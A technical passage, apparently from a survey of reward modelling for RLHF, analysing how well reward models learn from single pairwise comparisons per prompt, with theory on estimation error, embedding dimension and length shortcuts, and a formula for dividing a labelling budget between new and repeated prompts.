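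| True reward difference | Better response wins | Upsets expected in 10,000 comparisons | 1/σ′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2,689 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1,192 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 67 | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.5 | 22,000 |

The size of a reward gap can be estimated only from how often the lower-reward response wins. This happens in about 67 of 10,000 comparisons when the gap is 5 and about 25 when it is 6, so a few hundred labels are hardly enough to distinguish the two.

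If the two length effects in the brevity example are 5 and −5, the hundred brevity comparisons will contain 0.67 upsets on average, with a 51% chance of containing none. With no upsets, the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate of the brevity effect is −∞, just as it is for an isolated pair. The labels then make the direction of the preference clear but provide very little information about its size. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) describes the same trade-off in general, where a stronger signal makes the label easier to predict but can make the estimated probabilities worse.

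Limiting the length of θ keeps the estimate finite, but Li and Xu point out that when the labels are this one-sided, the limit largely determines the estimate's size. They derive how many comparisons are enough for the unrestricted estimate to exist and be unique with high probability. This number depends on the chosen pairs.

The lemma overstates how much large reward gaps increase the error. Its proof uses the same noise bound for every label, although labels on lopsided pairs vary less. Large-sample theory gives an error proportional to 1/√γ at worst, a factor of about 12 when 1/γ = 150. This worst case occurs only if most pairs are as lopsided as the reward range allows.

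A developer who generates new pairs during training can avoid most of the problem by choosing stronger responses to compare against. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain that if the second response always comes from the reference policy, an improved policy's response wins almost every time, even when it is still far from the best, so the label adds little information. Their method draws the second response from a policy that they update at intervals. The number of comparisons it needs grows polynomially with the reward range, while earlier bounds for this setting grew exponentially.

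Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* for reward functions that need not be linear. In each round, their algorithm receives a new prompt, picks two responses, and gets one label. One response is the best according to the current fit. The other is chosen for a combination of high estimated reward and disagreement among the reward functions that fit the data almost as well. The exponential factor remains only in a term that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. The algorithm has to search over all those reward functions, which would be hard for a large network. Neither approach helps with an existing dataset, where the pairs are fixed.

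### The comparison graph as a special case

A model that gives each prompt-response pair its own free score is also linear. Its features are one-hot, meaning each pair has a feature equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. θ is then the list of scores, and each z contains a 1, a −1 and otherwise zeros. Σ is 1/n times the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records which lines join which points. Both Zhu and colleagues and Li and Xu recover classical ranking in this way. If the graph is connected, as it is for a chatbot leaderboard, the data leave only an added constant undetermined, and requiring the scores to sum to zero fixes it.

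If each response has its own reward parameter, n prompts compared once each give d = 2n parameters, so √(d/n) stays at √2 as n grows. With a linear reward on embeddings, d is fixed, so √(d/n) shrinks as n grows. The label on one prompt also helps estimate the reward on another whenever their feature differences are not orthogonal.

Li and Xu also list a hybrid model, in which each item has shared features and its own residual score. With single comparisons, the residuals would be as hard to estimate as free scores. A large network that first learns shared patterns and then memorizes individual labels behaves somewhat like this hybrid.

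### Margin and connectivity

A developer cares less about the average error on the compared pairs than about how the model ranks responses on new prompts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, relate the two using margin and connectivity. The margin of a test pair is its true reward difference. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the fitted model still ranks the pair correctly. Connectivity, written λ_conn, measures how well the training comparisons constrain reward differences on the test pairs. Any two reward functions in the model class have an average squared disagreement about reward differences on the training pairs, and another on the test pairs. λ_conn is the smallest ratio of the first average to the second over all such pairs of functions.

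Their accuracy bound holds for every threshold k > 0:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D × complexity / (k²λ_conn).

Here D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model class and falls with n. For one-hot features, connectivity depends on the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, which is zero when the graph is disconnected. For linear rewards, the corresponding quantity is the smallest eigenvalue of the training covariance after rescaling by the test covariance.

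In the brevity example, if 1% of test prompts ask for brevity, as in the training data, connectivity is 1. If half of them do, connectivity falls to 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the upper bound on the squared error becomes 50 times larger.

The bound covers any bounded class of reward functions, but its squared error shrinks only as 1/√n. Halving the typical error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas the linear lemma requires four times as many.

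Pukdee and colleagues tested both quantities on synthetic data with 16 items, each of which served as both a prompt and a response. A small neural network defined the true rewards. When they spaced the rewards evenly without changing their order, the fitted model ranked pairs more accurately. The gain was largest with few comparisons and on pairs whose rewards had originally been closest. They then varied how they chose the losing responses. Drawing nearly all of them from the worst or the best responses reduced connectivity from about 3.3 to below 0.04 and lowered accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure.

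These results can be reconciled with the advice to compare responses that are close in reward, because close comparisons make it easier to measure the size of a difference, while wide margins make it easier to get the order right. Both effects appeared in a third experiment, where multiplying all true rewards by a constant widened the margins but lowered connectivity. Choosing the losing responses to maximize connectivity then improved accuracy only when the constant was large, because with a small constant the margins were too narrow for better connectivity to help.

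To test on real data, the team trained linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and SHP, which uses Reddit votes. They tested the models on UltraFeedback pairs relabeled by another reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
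| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, which fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but did slightly better. Annotators also judged different things in different datasets, so a model trained on safety labels may mispredict the test labels for reasons unrelated to coverage. Connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback's connectivity with its own test set is only 0.0009. With 4,096 coordinates in the embedding and 10,000 pairs, the smallest eigenvalue is probably mostly noise.

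The linear lemma's bound is loose for these numbers. √(d/n) is about 0.64 before multiplying by 1/γ, so the lemma would guarantee almost nothing about a model that reached 82% accuracy. The bound is probably loose because rewards depend mainly on a limited number of directions in the embedding. The lemma is more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting its size.

### What the fit converges to when the model is wrong

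All these guarantees assume that some θ reproduces people's preferences. This assumption fails if the features leave out something people care about, or if people's choices don't follow any reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit then converges to the model whose win probabilities have the smallest average KL divergence from the true ones. KL divergence here is the extra cross-entropy loss from using the model's probability instead of the true one. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so a different mix of comparisons can produce a different reward from the same preferences.

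Cyclic preferences are the standard example of preferences that no reward can represent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Pukdee and colleagues added such cycles to their synthetic preferences without changing the best-fitting reward. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as it did without cycles. The average error in the win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 without cycles.

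A wrong model can also reverse a ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a three-item example in which the fit ranks B above A, although A is the best on reflection. To see how this can happen, suppose people choose A over B and A over C only 52.5% of the time, perhaps because A's advantage is hard to notice, but choose B over C 73% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by the sum of their win rates against the other items. B's sum is 1.21 and A's is 1.05, so the fit ranks B first even though people choose A more often than not against both B and C.

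Pukdee and colleagues offer a way to spot data that may not suit the Bradley-Terry model. A Bradley-Terry reward always exists if the winning and losing responses are statistically independent given the prompt, so they warn about datasets in which someone made the preferred response by editing the rejected one. The warning is reasonable, but dependence alone is weak evidence of a poor fit, because the winner and loser are usually dependent even when a developer samples two responses and an annotator chooses between them exactly as the model describes.

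Missing features are a more common problem. If the brevity example has only the feature ℓ, the model must use one length effect for all prompts. The estimated effect converges to 0.98, close to the true effect of 1 on ordinary prompts. The model therefore predicts that the longer response will win 73% of the time on brevity prompts too, where the true figure is 27%. If 30% of prompts asked for brevity, the estimate would converge to 0.37 instead. In both cases, more data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

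Standard checks would barely reveal the mistake. When 1% of prompts are brevity prompts, held-out accuracy is 72.6%, compared with 73.1% for the correct model. This gap is about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 test comparisons. Connectivity doesn't reveal the mistake either, because it covers only reward functions that the model can express. With the single feature ℓ, it equals 1 whatever the share of brevity prompts.

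A linear layer on a frozen embedding can learn the brevity preference only if some direction in the embedding already reflects the combination of request and length. Training the whole network, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can create such a direction, but the linear lemma no longer applies because the features change during training.

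## Neural reward models and the role of smoothness

A neural network can represent preferences that a weighted sum of fixed features cannot, but we then have to estimate a whole function from the comparisons instead of d weights. A comparison on one prompt can still provide information about rewards on other prompts if the reward is smooth, meaning that prompt-response pairs with nearby embeddings have similar rewards.

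Suppose that each embedding is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and divide the embedding space into cells of width h. If the reward is smooth, all responses in a cell have nearly the same reward, so the cell can be treated as a single item. Each response appears in only one comparison, but its cell can appear in many. Narrower cells make the shared reward more accurate but leave fewer comparisons for each cell. There are (1/h)^d cells, so a width of 0.1 gives 10,000 cells when d = 4 and 10^4096 when d = 4,096. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has 200,000 responses, which is 20 per cell on average at d = 4 and practically none at d = 4,096.

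### The convergence theorem

A network does not divide the space into cells, but a similar trade-off limits its accuracy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on the Bradley-Terry model, prove a bound on the error in the fitted preference probabilities. Let p₀ be the true probability that the first response wins and p̂ the fitted one. Their measure of error is the truncated KL risk,

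R_B = E[p₀ min(B, log(p₀/p̂)) + (1 − p₀) min(B, log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p̂)))],

where the average is over new pairs and B is at least 2. Without the cap B, a single overconfident prediction could make the average infinite. If a response has a 27% chance of winning and the model gives it no chance, the ordinary KL divergence is infinite, but the truncated one is 0.31 for B = 2.

For large enough n, the theorem states that

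R_B ≤ C · B · L · log²(n) · n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

where L is the number of layers in the network and C does not depend on n. It uses these assumptions:

- The true reward is a fixed function of a known embedding with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The reward function has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that rewards at distance t differ by at most Qt^β, for some constant Q. For β = 2, it means roughly that the slope and curvature are bounded too.
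- Lopsided pairs are rare. For every t, the share of pairs in which a given response has a win probability of t or less is at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1.
- The network has weights no larger than 1, most of them zero. Its width and its number of non-zero weights grow with n at set rates, and its depth grows at least as fast as log n.
- Training brings the loss close to the lowest value that such a network can reach.
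- The comparisons are independent, and the new pairs come from the same distribution.

The smoothness assumption already implies the condition on lopsided pairs, with α = 1. It keeps every reward between −Q and Q, so no win probability can fall below 1/(1 + e^(2Q)). The constant in the condition can still be as large as 1 + e^(2Q), which is about 22,000 for Q = 5.

The assumptions about the network are further from practice. Reward models usually have billions of non-zero weights, and developers often stop training early to keep the loss from reaching its minimum.

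The rate comes from balancing two errors:

1. A network with about M^(d/β) non-zero weights can match a smooth reward to within about 1/M everywhere.
2. This approximation adds about M^(−(1+α)) to the risk.
3. Estimating the weights from n comparisons adds about M^(d/β)/n, up to logarithms.
4. The two errors are equal when M = n^(β/((1+α)β+d)), which gives the rate in the theorem.

As in the linear proof, none of these steps requires a prompt to appear twice.

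### How dimension affects the bound

With α = 1 and β = 2, the exponent is 4/(4 + d). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound therefore takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as many comparisons.

| Embedding dimension d | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | 2.4 times |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 16 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| 64 | n^(−1/17) | 131,072 times |
| 4,096 | n^(−1/1025) | 2^1025 times, or about 4 × 10^308 |

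At d = 4,096, the size of the embeddings in Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, doubling the data lowers the bound by less than 0.1%. Getting the same rate as at d = 4 would require β = 2,048, which is more smoothness than anybody has reason to expect. The constant also depends on d. The number of weights that the network in step 1 may need includes the factor (d + β + 1)^(d+3), which exceeds 800,000 even at d = 4.

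*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It bounds the squared error in the reward by a term of order n^(−β/(d+2β)), again up to logarithms. With β = 2, halving that term takes 16 times as much data at d = 4 and 2^2050 times as much at d = 4,096.

They also show that clear preferences make it easier to pick the best response, because a moderate error in the estimated reward then rarely changes which response ranks first. With no assumption about clarity, halving the bound on the reward lost by picking the top-scored response takes 4,096 times as much data at d = 4. This factor falls towards 16 as preferences approach the clearest case in the analysis. But these results assume that all prompts share a fixed, finite set of responses, with enough comparisons to connect the responses, and free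 text has no such set.

Both theorems give upper limits on the error, so they do not show that learning a reward from a large embedding is impossible, but they also do not explain why it works with thousands of comparisons. Real rewards must have some structure beyond smoothness, and the obvious candidate is that they depend on only a few directions of the embedding. If a reward changed along only four known directions, the calculation for d = 4 would apply however long the embedding was. Luo and colleagues' simulation has this kind of structure. It has ten inputs, but the true reward is a sine of one weighted sum of the transformed inputs. Networks of many different sizes came close to the lowest loss of reward with 16,384 training comparisons.

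### Evidence on the effective dimension

A linear reward θ·φ is the extreme case, because it changes only along the direction θ. Most of the data goes into finding that direction, which explains the d/n in the linear bound on squared error. Even fewer comparisons are needed if most of the weights are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) prove in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that with k non-zero weights the best possible rate is k log(d/k)/n. The method that attains this rate has to search over all sets of k features, which is infeasible for large d. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights comes close to this rate, provided that the relevant features vary separately enough in the data.

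They tried this penalty on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model, whose embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, with a public version of Anthropic's preference data. The fitted reward used about 90 coordinates (4.5%) with 800 comparisons and about 150 (7.5%) with 3,200. Accuracy was at least 3% higher than without the penalty. On Reddit votes, the percentages of coordinates used were almost the same. When they trained the whole network and applied the penalty only to the last layer, the accuracy gain was 0.9%.

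These counts are not estimates of the true k, because the penalty weakens as n grows, so more coordinates survive, and the results don't show where the count would level off. A reward can also depend on a single direction that involves every coordinate. Still, the experiment shows that a small part of the embedding can support useful predictions. With k = 150, k log(d/k) is about 390, so the sparse rate is about five times better than d/n.

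Even if the reward depended on only 150 coordinates, halving the smoothness theorem's bound for an arbitrary smooth reward would still take about 400 billion times the data. For the bound to be useful, the reward would also have to be simple along the directions it uses, for example close to linear.

Transfer between subjects is indirect evidence of shared structure. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using votes as labels. They trained another model only on pairs from the site's mathematics board. The two models were 62.8% and 62.9% accurate on human judgments from Chatbot Arena. Much of what a model learns from votes on mathematics answers thus seems to apply to general chat, although this could include shortcuts such as a preference for longer answers.

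Some newer methods choose a low-dimensional space before learning preferences. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to propose qualities that may affect people's choices, finds the matching directions in the embedding, and restricts preference learning to those directions. This requires fewer comparisons if the proposed qualities include the ones people care about.

### From probabilities to reward differences

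The theorem concerns win probabilities, so further steps are needed to reach a result about rewards. A standard inequality bounds the average of (√p₀ − √p̂)² by half the truncated KL risk. This limits how many pairs can have large errors, although it does not bound the error on any particular pair. If the average squared error is e, at most 1% of pairs can have a squared error above 100e. This is why Sun and colleagues claim accurate reward differences only on "a large subset of the embedding space".

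On that subset, the error in the reward difference equals

|√p₀ − √p̂| × (√p₀ + √p̂) / (p̃(1 − p̃)),

for some probability p̃ between p₀ and p̂. The second factor is about 5.7 for an even pair. If p₀ is the weaker response's chance of winning and p̂ is already close to it, the factor rises to 20 at a chance of 1% and 63 at 0.1%.

For very lopsided pairs, the fitted reward difference may have no bound. Suppose √p₀ and √p̂ are known to differ by at most 0.05. If the weaker response wins at most 0.25% of the time, which means the true rewards differ by about 6 or more, the fitted probability could be zero and the fitted reward difference infinite.

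The pairs outside the subset may also share a feature, like the brevity prompts in the earlier example. The linear model has a formula for the precision of the estimate on such prompts, but the neural theorem provides nothing similar.

### Order consistency

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses can settle for order consistency. For any two prompt-response pairs, this requires that

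(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0,

so that the learned reward r̂ puts them in the same order as the true reward r. With comparisons only within prompts, the realistic goal is the correct order among responses to the same prompt.

Noisy labels can identify the right order if annotators are correct more often than not. Suppose they choose the better response in a pair with probability ξ. A model that ranks the pair correctly matches a new label with probability ξ, and one that reverses it does so with probability 1 − ξ, so reversing a pair lowers the probability of a match by 2ξ − 1. If ξ is 73% on every pair and a model matches 69% of new labels, it has reversed about 9% of the pairs. Reversing near-ties lowers agreement much less because ξ is close to 50%, so a model can misorder many of them and still predict labels well.

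Sun and colleagues' formal guarantee is much more demanding. If a model disagrees with at most a fraction δε of new labels, with ε below 0.15, it orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly. κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are less accurate than the guarantee requires, and the required accuracy is always above 90%. Even with κ = 0 and the best choice of δ and ε, the guaranteed share exceeds 50% only if the model disagrees with fewer than 1.6% of labels. In the paper's default experiments, 28–30% of the labels are wrong, so even the true reward would disagree with them far too often for the guarantee to apply.

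Because only the order of responses matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues also train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one prompt and response, whether that response won its comparison. They use the classifier's log-odds as the score. If opponents come from the same distribution, responses with higher rewards win more often, so the score preserves the order of responses within a prompt.

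The log-odds of winning against a mix of opponents do not preserve the sizes of reward differences. Suppose half of the opponents have a reward of 3 and half have −3. A response with a reward of 0 wins 50% of its comparisons, and one with a reward of 1 wins 55%. The true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.2 in the log-odds. Training with a KL penalty would then weigh the gain in reward wrongly against the penalty. The scores also no longer give the probability that one particular response beats another.

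In simulations with 40,000 labels, each reward model picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. Classifiers generally got higher gold reward than Bradley-Terry models when about 30% or more of the labels were wrong. With fewer than 15% wrong, the Bradley-Terry models did as well or better. Giving up estimates of the size of reward differences therefore seems most worthwhile when labels are noisy, as single human judgments often are.

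### Measured accuracy on new prompts

None of these theorems predicts the accuracy of an actual reward model, so developers have to measure it on held-out comparisons. When each prompt is compared only once, the held-out comparisons nearly always involve prompts that were not in the training data.

An early estimate comes from Bai and colleagues, who fitted this formula to their helpfulness data:

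accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, and doubling the model's size adds half a point. The formula did not carry over to a dataset of summaries, where behaviour changed sharply between models with 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

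The WorldPM experiments are much larger. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, each made from two answers to the same post. Every model made a single pass through the data. The team then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, and the benefit of more data depended on what the test required:

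- On responses with planted flaws, such as factual errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data for all three model sizes.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two test sets and got worse on some harder ones, while the smallest model improved on none.
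- On subjective preferences from Chatbot Arena, expert annotators and GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every size.

The results on checkable answers fit the idea that nearby embeddings have similar rewards. A small model may give almost identical embeddings to two solutions that differ by one digit, and more comparisons help little until the model can represent the difference. The lack of progress on subjective preferences has several possible causes. StackExchange voters may value different things from chat users, and the test labels are noisy. Adjusting for length and formatting made the 72-billion-parameter model better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, but more data still did not help.

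The team then fine-tuned on three preference datasets, starting from either the ordinary language model or its WorldPM version. The table gives accuracy on the Chatbot Arena judgments after adjusting for length and formatting.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | 7B, ordinary start | 7B, WorldPM start | 72B, ordinary start | 72B, WorldPM start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
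| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

With ordinary initialization, increasing the number of pairs from 7,000 to 800,000 raised accuracy by about three points, and using a model ten times larger raised it by one to two. With WorldPM initialization, the extra pairs added about two points and the larger model added about two to three. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labels, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of pairs. UltraFeedback has 14 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but gave almost the same accuracy, perhaps because of the quality of its labels.

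A better starting point helped most where comparisons were scarce. On OffsetBias, a test in which the wrong answers are well written, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 86.6% with a WorldPM start and 7,000 pairs, compared with 83.4% with an ordinary start and 800,000 pairs. The WorldPM start itself took 15 million pairs but needed no new annotation.

All these gains grow slowly, roughly logarithmically. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also finds that the gains from optimizing against a reward model grow slowly, but its data have 300 pairs per prompt.

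### What the embedding contributes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the embedding more directly, using a summarization dataset with synthetic labels in which most simulated users prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one. For users seen in training, a small network on frozen embeddings predicted 79.5% of preferences correctly. Training the underlying language model as well raised this to 92.8%. The labels depended only on length and the type of user, so the frozen embeddings apparently did not represent even summary length in a form the small network could use well. The smoothness theorem assumes a fixed embedding, so it does not cover the more accurate version.

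The starting model also influences judgments that the comparisons don't determine. *RewardBench 2* tested reward models on answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This tendency remained after the team grouped the reward models by training data, although the data also mattered. Two developers who start from different models could therefore fit the same comparisons and get different rewards on new prompts.

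### Length and other shortcuts

As in the brevity example, it takes far fewer comparisons to estimate the average effect of length than to estimate the exceptions to it. A model can therefore learn that people generally prefer longer answers well before it learns when they want a short one.

Wang and colleagues observed this while training WorldPM. Very early on, the model was 82% accurate on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% accurate where they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. People tended to prefer longer answers, but the models' predictions followed length more closely than the human votes did. This excess reliance on length shrank with more data and larger models, so at least some of it came from insufficient training.

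*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether a reward model can change its preference to suit the prompt. The benchmark starts with responses in different styles and adds a prompt written for each. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise definition, and a chatty explanation with a request for a talk to teenagers. A model that judged only style would prefer the same response both times and be right about half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%, and an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters averaged 64.7%. A model would score 70% if it followed the prompt on 40% of pairs and judged the rest by style alone.

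Reward models take the prompt into account to some extent. *Poolwise* (2026) scored responses under their original prompts and under other prompts, and the original prompt gave the highest score 94–97% of the time. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt beat randomly chosen ones only about 20% of the time, which is chance level. The high scores therefore came mainly from the match between prompt and response. Even with the fixed reply, two models scored the original prompt higher than closely related ones, so part of their preference came from the prompt alone.

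RMGAP is the harder of the two benchmarks because its responses are all on topic and differ in how well they suit the request. The other benchmark requires only a rough match of topic between question and answer. Reward models match topics well but are much less reliable at judging how well a response suits the request, and single-comparison data also provide the least evidence per prompt for that judgment.

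## Dividing a labelling budget between new prompts and repeated ones

A developer who can pay for 100,000 labels could compare responses to 100,000 prompts once each, or to 25,000 prompts four times each. Using more prompts covers more situations, while repeating comparisons gives a more reliable judgment on each prompt. The better plan depends mainly on how noisy the labels are relative to how much the prompts differ, and on how much a new prompt costs.

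### The budget formula

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a single average, such as how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. Let p(x) be the probability that the first model wins on prompt x. Write τ² for the variance of p(x) across prompts (this τ is unrelated to the KL weight in DPO) and s² for the average variance of a label around its own prompt's p(x). If annotators give m independent labels on each of n random prompts, the average of all the labels has variance

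(τ² + s²/m)/n.

A budget of B labels covers n = B/m prompts, so the variance is

(mτ² + s²)/B.

For a fixed number of labels, the variance of the estimate grows with m, the number of labels per prompt. If prompts are free, one label per prompt is therefore best, however noisy the labels are. A second label on an old prompt averages out label noise as well as a label on a new prompt does, but only the new prompt also averages out differences between prompts.

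Now suppose a new prompt costs as much as c labels. Each prompt then uses c + m units of the budget, so n = B/(c + m) and the variance is

(c + m)(τ² + s²/m)/B = (cτ² + s² + mτ² + cs²/m)/B.

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on m. Their sum is smallest when τ² = cs²/m², which gives

m = √(c·s²/τ²).

For example, when two models tie overall, a label has a total variance of 0.25, which could split into τ² = 0.05 and s² = 0.2. If c = 4, the best m is then √(4 × 0.2/0.05) = 4.

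| Labels per prompt | Variance × B, free prompts | Variance × B, c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

With c = 4, collecting one label per prompt gives a variance 56% higher than collecting four. Using half or twice the best number of labels per prompt raises the variance by only 12.5%, so rough estimates of τ² and s² are good enough.

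We can estimate s² from how often annotators disagree. Two people who judge the same pair disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so s² is half the average disagreement rate. The value s² = 0.2 corresponds to 40% disagreement, close to the 37% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives s² = 0.137. If s² were the same for two evenly matched models, τ² would be 0.113 and the best m for c = 4 would be about 2.

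The value of c varies a lot between projects. Prompts from user logs are cheap, but prompts from the same user tend to resemble each other. OpenAI's team therefore took at most 200 prompts from any user and removed prompts that shared a long opening. An expert-written prompt can cost more than several labels. Repeated labels are not especially cheap either, because each new annotator has to read the prompt and both responses.

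### What repeated labels add

The formula accounts for repeated labels only as a way to reduce noise, but they also show which pairs people disagree on. A single label can't distinguish a contentious pair from a clear one. With repeated labels, a developer can use the share of votes as a soft label, which gives the loss a finite target whenever the votes are split, or discard pairs on which annotators disagree.

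Repeated labels are also the most direct way to measure s² and τ², and they allow checks of the preference model that single labels do not. Not every prompt needs a second label. Adding one to 1,000 of 100,000 prompts raises the labelling cost by 1% and is enough to estimate a disagreement rate of about 40% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

### From an average to a reward model

A reward model predicts part of the variation between prompts, so only the part it misses is a reason to label new prompts rather than repeat old ones. Suppose the true reward difference on a pair is θ·z + u, where z is the feature difference and u is the part the features leave out. If u is always zero, ten labels on one pair provide as much information about θ as single labels on ten different prompts with the same z.

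*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards with d features and a fixed set of prompts, each with its own list of answers. However many prompts are available, an optimal plan for collecting labels never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 distinct ones, and it may include repeated labelling of the same prompts. This limit is 55 prompts for 10 features, but about 8.4 million for an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, so it rarely matters there.

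If u is not zero, all labels on a prompt share the same u, so only more prompts can average it out. The variance of u then roughly replaces τ² in the budget formula, which makes new prompts most valuable when the embedding misses much of what people care about. Because embeddings are incomplete, this favours spreading labels across many prompts, but less strongly than the formula for a plain average implies.

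### Labelling each item once in crowdsourced data

Image classification has the same budget problem, and researchers there have tested single labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) bounds a classifier's excess error for a fixed number of labels, with r labels per item. Increasing r makes the combined label on each item more reliable but leaves fewer items to learn from. If all workers are equally accurate and unlabelled items are free, the bound is smallest at r = 1 when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

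Preference annotators could fall on either side of this threshold. If two annotators are each independently right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement implies an accuracy of about 84%, and Anthropic's 63% implies about 75%. This calculation assumes one response is better for everyone, so all disagreement is error.

The threshold comes from comparing upper bounds, and in experiments single labels did best far below it. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of images, a fifth of the simulated workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of labels were correct. One label per image still gave the lowest error with the team's own algorithm, which works as follows:

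1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions to estimate how often that worker is wrong, and in what way.
3. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible label by its probability given the worker's estimated reliability.

The standard method estimates workers' reliability from how often they agree with one another. When each image has only one label, there is no agreement to measure, so the method treats every worker as perfectly reliable. Its results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The best number of labels per image therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the workers.

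Labelling each image once also worked better with a budget of 1.2 million simulated labels on ImageNet and with 35,000 real annotations of objects in MS-COCO photographs. Khetan and colleagues conclude that when examples are cheap, it is better to label many once than a few repeatedly.

This algorithm may work less well for preferences. It requires a record of who gave each label, and each worker has to label many items. It also uses the model's predictions to estimate how accurate each worker is. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 91.5% accurate when trained on correct labels, while reward models often match only 60–70% of human labels. Unlike labelling a cat as a dog, disagreeing with a reward model may not be an error, because the annotator may simply prefer shorter answers.

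### Ranking several responses to one prompt

Repeating a label makes the estimate of one reward difference more precise. Ranking more responses measures additional differences on the same prompt, and the annotator reads the prompt only once. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so their 33,000 training prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

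The pairs contain less information than the same number of independent labels. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs but has only 362,880 possible outcomes, so it can carry at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for 36 independent yes-or-no labels. The pairs also share a prompt and an annotator, so one misreading can affect all of them. Adding more pairs on an ordinary prompt also can't show how people's preferences change when they ask for brevity.

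These correlations explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfit on shuffled pairs, and why OpenAI's team instead put all of a prompt's pairs in one update. The team also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so that a longer ranking did not count for more. Grouping the pairs also took less compute, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair.

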